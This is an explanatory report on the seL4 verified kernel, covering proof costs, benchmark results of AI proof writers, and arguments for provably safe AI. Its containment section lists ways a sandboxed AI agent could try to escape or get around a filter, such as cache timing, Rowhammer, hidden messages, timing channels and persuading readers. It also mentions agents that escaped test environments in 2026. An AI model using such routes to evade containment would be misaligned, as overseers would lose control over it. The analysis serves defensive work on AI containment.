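CertiKOS, another verified kernel, does not fit the square rule. Its specification has 1,400 lines, so the same calculation gives 16,000 lines of proof, but the actual proof has 95,000. Heiser warns against concluding too much from so few systems. The rule is a good reason to keep specifications small, but it does not predict a budget well.

He is more confident that the usual measure, lines of proof per line of code, is meaningless. For a function that sorts a list, one can prove only that the output is in order, or also that it contains the same numbers as the input. The second proof is much harder, even though the code is identical.

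Dividing a system into independent modules should reduce the cost of proof, but Heiser doubts that this would help with seL4, because nearly everything in the kernel is connected to everything else. He said that automatically verifying anything that complex in the near future had "a snowball's chance in hell". But he was thinking of automatic solvers, which are a different kind of tool from language models.

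### AI systems that write seL4 proofs

An Isabelle proof is a list of commands. Each command transforms the statements that remain to be proved, and the proof is complete when none are left. seL4's public proofs contain tens of thousands of theorems, so researchers can delete a human proof, give a model the theorem and see whether it finds a proof that Isabelle accepts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model, AutoReal-Prover, on existing seL4 proofs together with another model's explanations of about 200,000 proof steps. AutoReal-Prover writes a complete proof without consulting Isabelle as it writes. With up to 256 attempts per theorem, it proved 341 of 660 theorems, or 51.67%. With 5 attempts, it proved 37.12%.

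*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a small model with a search. The model proposes 128 possible next steps, and Isabelle tries them all. The system repairs some of the steps that fail and discards any result that is a duplicate or has a counterexample. It then continues from the most promising of the rest. If the search ends without a proof, the system calls Sledgehammer, an existing Isabelle tool that passes the problem to automatic solvers. The system proved 2,167 theorems, which the paper gives as 77.6% of those still valid in the benchmark. The paper's analysis of failures lists 692 unsolved theorems, which would make the rate about 76%. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%.

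These percentages are not directly comparable with each other or with earlier work, because the tests differed in both the theorems and the help.

| System | Theorems | Help beyond the theorem itself | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene, using GPT-4 | 340, selected by filters | The files the theorem depends on | 27.06% |
| AutoReal-Prover | 660, all those in ten important files | The definitions and lemmas from the human proof | 51.67% |
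| He and colleagues | About 2,800, from the FVEL benchmark | Isabelle's response to every step | 77.6% |

Success rates depend heavily on the choice of test. When He and colleagues ran Selene's method with GPT-4o on their own benchmark, it proved 5.6% of it. AutoReal-Prover also relied heavily on being told which definitions and lemmas to use. When Zhang and colleagues withheld that information on a subset of 105 theorems, its success rate fell from 54% to 23%.

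Both systems did best on short proofs. AutoReal-Prover's 341 successful proofs totalled 670 steps, or about two each. He and colleagues' system proved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, which is a better measure of the work saved than its 77.6% success rate.

He and colleagues also say that their system would save a human expert 79.8% of the effort. They get this figure by giving the system the first part of a human proof and checking whether it can finish the rest. But a one-line proof counts as much as a fifty-line one, and almost all of the saving comes from theorems that the system could prove without help. Even when given the first 90% of each human proof, the system finished only 86% of the proofs. Their preprint reports the same 77.6% success rate, so it is not a second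 result, but it uses a different formula for the saving and gives it as 71.1%.

A larger limitation is that people had already stated and proved all these theorems. In the original project, about 80% of the work on the first and larger stage of the proof went into establishing invariants, including working out which ones were needed. A benchmark of finished theorems leaves out finding the right invariants, as well as the experience of trying for weeks to prove a statement that turns out to be false.

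Neither system used a frontier model, but he and colleagues tried Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on a single theorem, that swapping two capabilities leaves no dangling pointers. The human proof has three steps, but both models failed even after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle, partly because they cited lemmas that don't exist. This is little evidence about what such models can do with proper tools. In another of the paper's experiments, on 200 theorems, the general-purpose model DeepSeek v3.2 proved 5.5% on its own and 52% with the search, relevant lemmas and Sledgehammer.

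The strongest results from late 2026 are about other software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof in Lean, another proof assistant, to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. For comparison, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally ran to 17 million lines. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found that proof with Claude and released it in November 2026, and the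 Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

seL4's entire collection of proofs, by comparison, has grown to well over a million lines. Length is a bad measure of difficulty here too, since machines can be long-winded: He and colleagues' system needed 29 steps for one theorem that the seL4 team had proved with a single compound command. But these projects go far beyond filling in short proofs, and they make the seL4 benchmark scores look out of date.

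These results do not settle whether AI could have verified seL4. The 123 libraries can be verified separately, whereas the kernel's parts all depend on shared invariants. Selected security properties are also a weaker claim than functional correctness. A good test would be to give a current model a change like reply capabilities, including the statements that turned out to be false, and see whether it could repair the proof in less than a person-year.

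## seL4 as a precedent for provably safe AI

Many people who want AI to write proofs hope for guarantees about AI systems themselves. They cite seL4, or verified software like it, in three arguments, which the kernel supports to very different degrees. The precedent argument is that people have proved a real and useful system correct, so proof can scale to things that matter. The containment argument is that if an untrusted AI system runs on seL4, its isolation no longer depends on the kernel happening to be free of bugs. The falling-cost argument is that AI systems now write proofs, which makes verification cheaper, so people can verify far more software.

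### Does a proved kernel show that proof scales?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a safety specification. The main text mentions seL4 once, as an example of the "entire formal operating systems" that people have built and proved "with gargantuan effort". They add that AI will have to do this work quickly and at scale. So they use seL4 as evidence that such proofs are possible, but that people can't produce enough of them. The example is smaller than they suggest, since seL4 is only a kernel and not an entire operating system.

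seL4 does show that a program people depend on can have a proof, and that engineers can keep the proof up to date through 17 years of changes. It is weaker evidence about scale. The team succeeded partly by keeping the kernel tiny, and the effort seems to grow with the square of the specification.

Klein gave two reasons for more optimism in a 2014 interview with MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. First, designers of larger systems can divide them into parts and let a kernel like seL4 keep the parts separate. If two components have no connection, proof engineers can verify each one alone. Klein's team could at first make little use of abstraction, because everything in a microkernel depends on everything else. Second, later proofs take less effort. The team proved integrity from the specification alone, with a twentieth of the effort that the original code proof took.

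The verification of LionsOS will be a good test of whether this works for a complete operating system. Anjana Rajan, who used to lead White House policy on formal methods for national security, is wary. She argued in her keynote at the seL4 Summit in September that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability", because every component can meet its specification while the whole system remains unpredictable.

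The seL4 precedent also gives no assurance about a system that nobody has verified. *Right to History* (2026) describes PunkGo, a program that checks and logs what AI agents do. PunkGo's security depends on the assumption that its code is correct. The paper compares this to seL4 before verification and leaves a machine-checked proof to future work.

### What guaranteed safe AI would have to prove

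*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed version of the wider ambition. It never mentions seL4, although Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. It comes closest when it warns, citing Rowhammer, that attackers have hacked some formally verified systems through the hardware. But each of the proposal's three components resembles something in seL4's proofs.

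| Component | In guaranteed safe AI | Nearest equivalent in seL4's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How the AI system's actions affect the world | How the processor and memory behave |
| Safety specification | Which effects are acceptable | The abstract specification and the security policy |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI system meets the specification, according to the model | Isabelle/HOL |

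In the formal definition, a policy π takes everything the AI system has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The verifier calculates or estimates the safety specification ψ(π, *m*), a number between 0 and 1, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

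"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. seL4's proof would probably reach level 9, which includes formal proofs that failure is impossible according to the model. Level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read.

A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. seL4's model can be right for billions of steps because manufacturers work hard to make processors behave as documented, but nobody builds the rest of the world to a specification.

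### The critics and their answers

The two most substantial critiques of guaranteed safe AI are Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, answers both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson argues that any proofs we can produce "will not be guarantees about the world itself". One example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the code would not make it fail, but no guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. Similarly, the seL4 proofs did not guarantee that Boeing's helicopter would stay in the air when it flew over Arizona.

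Hatfield-Dodds adds that neural networks are far too big to verify. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters. Treating the parameters as exact real numbers would simplify the task, but computers round them, and rounding causes bugs. There is also no specification to verify a neural network against. seL4's abstract specification defines the permitted results of each system call, but nobody can define the permitted results of "help this customer with a tax question".

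The main proposals do not call for verifying a language model. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed programs to be ordinary verified code, and would use neural networks mainly to discover algorithms and proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues can leave the AI system as a black box and check its outputs. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best, and so far that looks right, since the leading AI systems are still neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction about theorem proving, which they suspected in 2023 was on the verge of a revolution, has held up better.

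Checking outputs requires a world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. Ammann replies that the model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model can specify only that a temperature stays below 50, provided that is true.

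seL4's proofs already use this method: they allow a user program to do anything at all with the memory it can access. This works because the hardware limits what the program can reach. Engineers who model a power grid can take limits from physics. But if a person reads an AI system's advice, the only safe assumption may be that they could do almost anything, and then the model rules out almost nothing.

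One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anybody would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible at all. That goes too far, since seL4 has one. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for electrical grids and supply chains.

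DNA synthesis is a harder case. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they operate. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann suggests a cautious test that would reject a virus's DNA if any protein it codes for could help the virus enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would miss toxins, which Dalrymple and colleagues want to screen out too. They mention a narrower goal, machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If biologists supply a list of those pathogens, checking an order against it is an ordinary software problem, much closer to the one seL4's developers solved.

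Tegmark and Omohundro argue more generally from Gödel's completeness theorem. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is a good reason to distrust unproved software when the attacker is very capable. The argument doesn't answer Dickson, because the theorem applies to a formal description of the computer, and Rowhammer exploits behavior that the description leaves out.

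Quinn Dougherty, who writes the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2026), takes a middle position. A proof shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification may not describe the world correctly, so Dougherty treats verified software as one strong layer of defence among several. seL4's record fits this view better than either side's boldest claims.

### An AI agent in a virtual machine

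The containment argument requires proving much less, because nobody has to specify good behaviour. Containment has also become more urgent because AI agents escaped from their training and testing environments in 2026, as *Airlock* (2026) notes.

Current sandboxes mostly rely on unverified software. A container, for example, shares the host's Linux kernel, so a bug in that kernel may let the agent escape. Wang and Zheng's *Sandlock* (2026) discusses containers and small virtual machines, and proposes a lighter alternative that uses Linux's own security features. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of AI coding agents run no sandbox at all, so they could gain a lot from an ordinary one before they needed a verified kernel.

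Suppose a company puts a coding agent in a virtual machine on seL4. The agent has full administrator rights over its own copy of Linux. The virtual machine has capabilities for its own memory and for one channel to a filter, a small separate program that reads each message and either passes it to the network driver or blocks it.

| What the agent tries | What the theorems guarantee |
|---|---|
| Change the filter's code or data | It can't |
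| Use the network card directly | It can't, because it has no capability for the card |
| Gain capabilities outside the policy | It can't |
| Read a key that belongs to another virtual machine | It can't, if the two are in separate domains and the policy allows no flow between them |
| Work out the key from cache timing | Nothing |
| Flip bits in memory by exploiting a hardware fault | Nothing |
| Send a harmful message that the filter accepts | Nothing |
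| Persuade a person who reads a permitted message | Nothing |

The guarantees hold however clever the agent is, which testing could not establish. But they depend on the proofs' assumptions and on the processor. seL4 still has no integrity or confidentiality proof for 64-bit Intel processors, which are common in servers. The language model will often run on graphics processors in a data centre, with only its tools inside the virtual machine. The channel must then also carry traffic to and from the model, and the theorems don't cover the computers at the other end.

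Much of the remaining risk is in the filter. In the MIRI interview, Klein described a similar design for a device whose log no other component may overwrite. Engineers can put a filter in front of the file system that refuses any request to write to the log, instead of proving that every component leaves the log alone. Such a filter is easy to write and prove correct because "a request to write to this file" has an exact meaning, unlike "malicious code". Whether a piece of code does harm can depend on where it runs.

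Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, argues that no agent should act until software has proved that the action complies with formal business rules. This could work well for exact rules such as "never spend more than $500 without approval". But a verified filter for such rules would still have the gap that Sison described, because a filter spends much of its time waiting for messages.

The company could also restrict what the agent can say. Ammann suggests accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The agent can give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information. A free-text reply of 1,000 characters can carry up to 8,000 bits, which leaves ample room for hidden messages or manipulation. The agent could still send information through the timing of its replies, unless the filter releases every reply at a fixed time. Also,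 few of the tasks people give coding agents have only one correct answer.

Klein told MIRI that programs that do their own reasoning were "closer to science fiction than reality". If a system could behave in truly unexpected ways, he said, nobody could verify that it was safe, and people would have to deal with it "more like you deal with people". For autonomous vehicles he recommended a simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller watches a complex one and takes over if the vehicle leaves its safe limits. Ammann proposes a version of this design for advanced AI. It works better for systems that can return to a safe state, such as a drone that can land, than for agents that take irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

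### Cheaper proofs

Kleppmann (2025) uses seL4 in his December blog post *Prediction* to show how much work verification used to take. Each line of C required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than verification would. He expects AI to change this, and points out that a model's mistakes do little harm because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs.

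Kleppmann's baseline is too high because it includes research and reusable tools. At the rate the seL4 team estimated for a second, similar kernel, verifying a line of C would take a little over an hour. But he was right about the direction, as this year's proofs about 123 open-source libraries show.

In 2014, Klein thought it unlikely that anyone would verify a program like seL4 that hadn't been designed for verification, though he said this might change in five to ten years. Those proofs cover only selected security properties of existing libraries, which is easier than what he had in mind, but they are a large step towards it. Klein still considered it better to verify from the start, because a serious flaw is much harder to fix once the design is settled.

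Bugs are also becoming more dangerous because attackers can use AI to find them, which strengthens Kleppmann's case. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of open-source programming languages, told the seL4 Summit that AI analysis of code had gone from "annoying AI-slop" in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026.

Ammann uses seL4 as an example in the falling-cost argument, describing the kernel and DARPA's HACMS programme as successes that didn't spread because they required so much skilled labour. Ammann also credits HACMS with showing that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs. The helicopter trial didn't show that, because the camera software still ran on ordinary Linux.

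Even when proofs take little effort to write, they need a specification, and Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move there. Some software is also written in languages that lack the mathematical definitions a proof would need. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of the old language COBOL, where a 1990s attempt to define what programs mean covered only 40% of the language. AI could help write such definitions, but a proof checker cannot check whether they match what real compilers do. Someone has to test that, as researchers did when they compared the model of Arm instructions with real processors.

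Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI systems. Even if developers offered only verified tools, somebody could turn one into an agent by running it in a simple loop that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries that step out. The agent could then use bug-free software to do something that nobody wanted.
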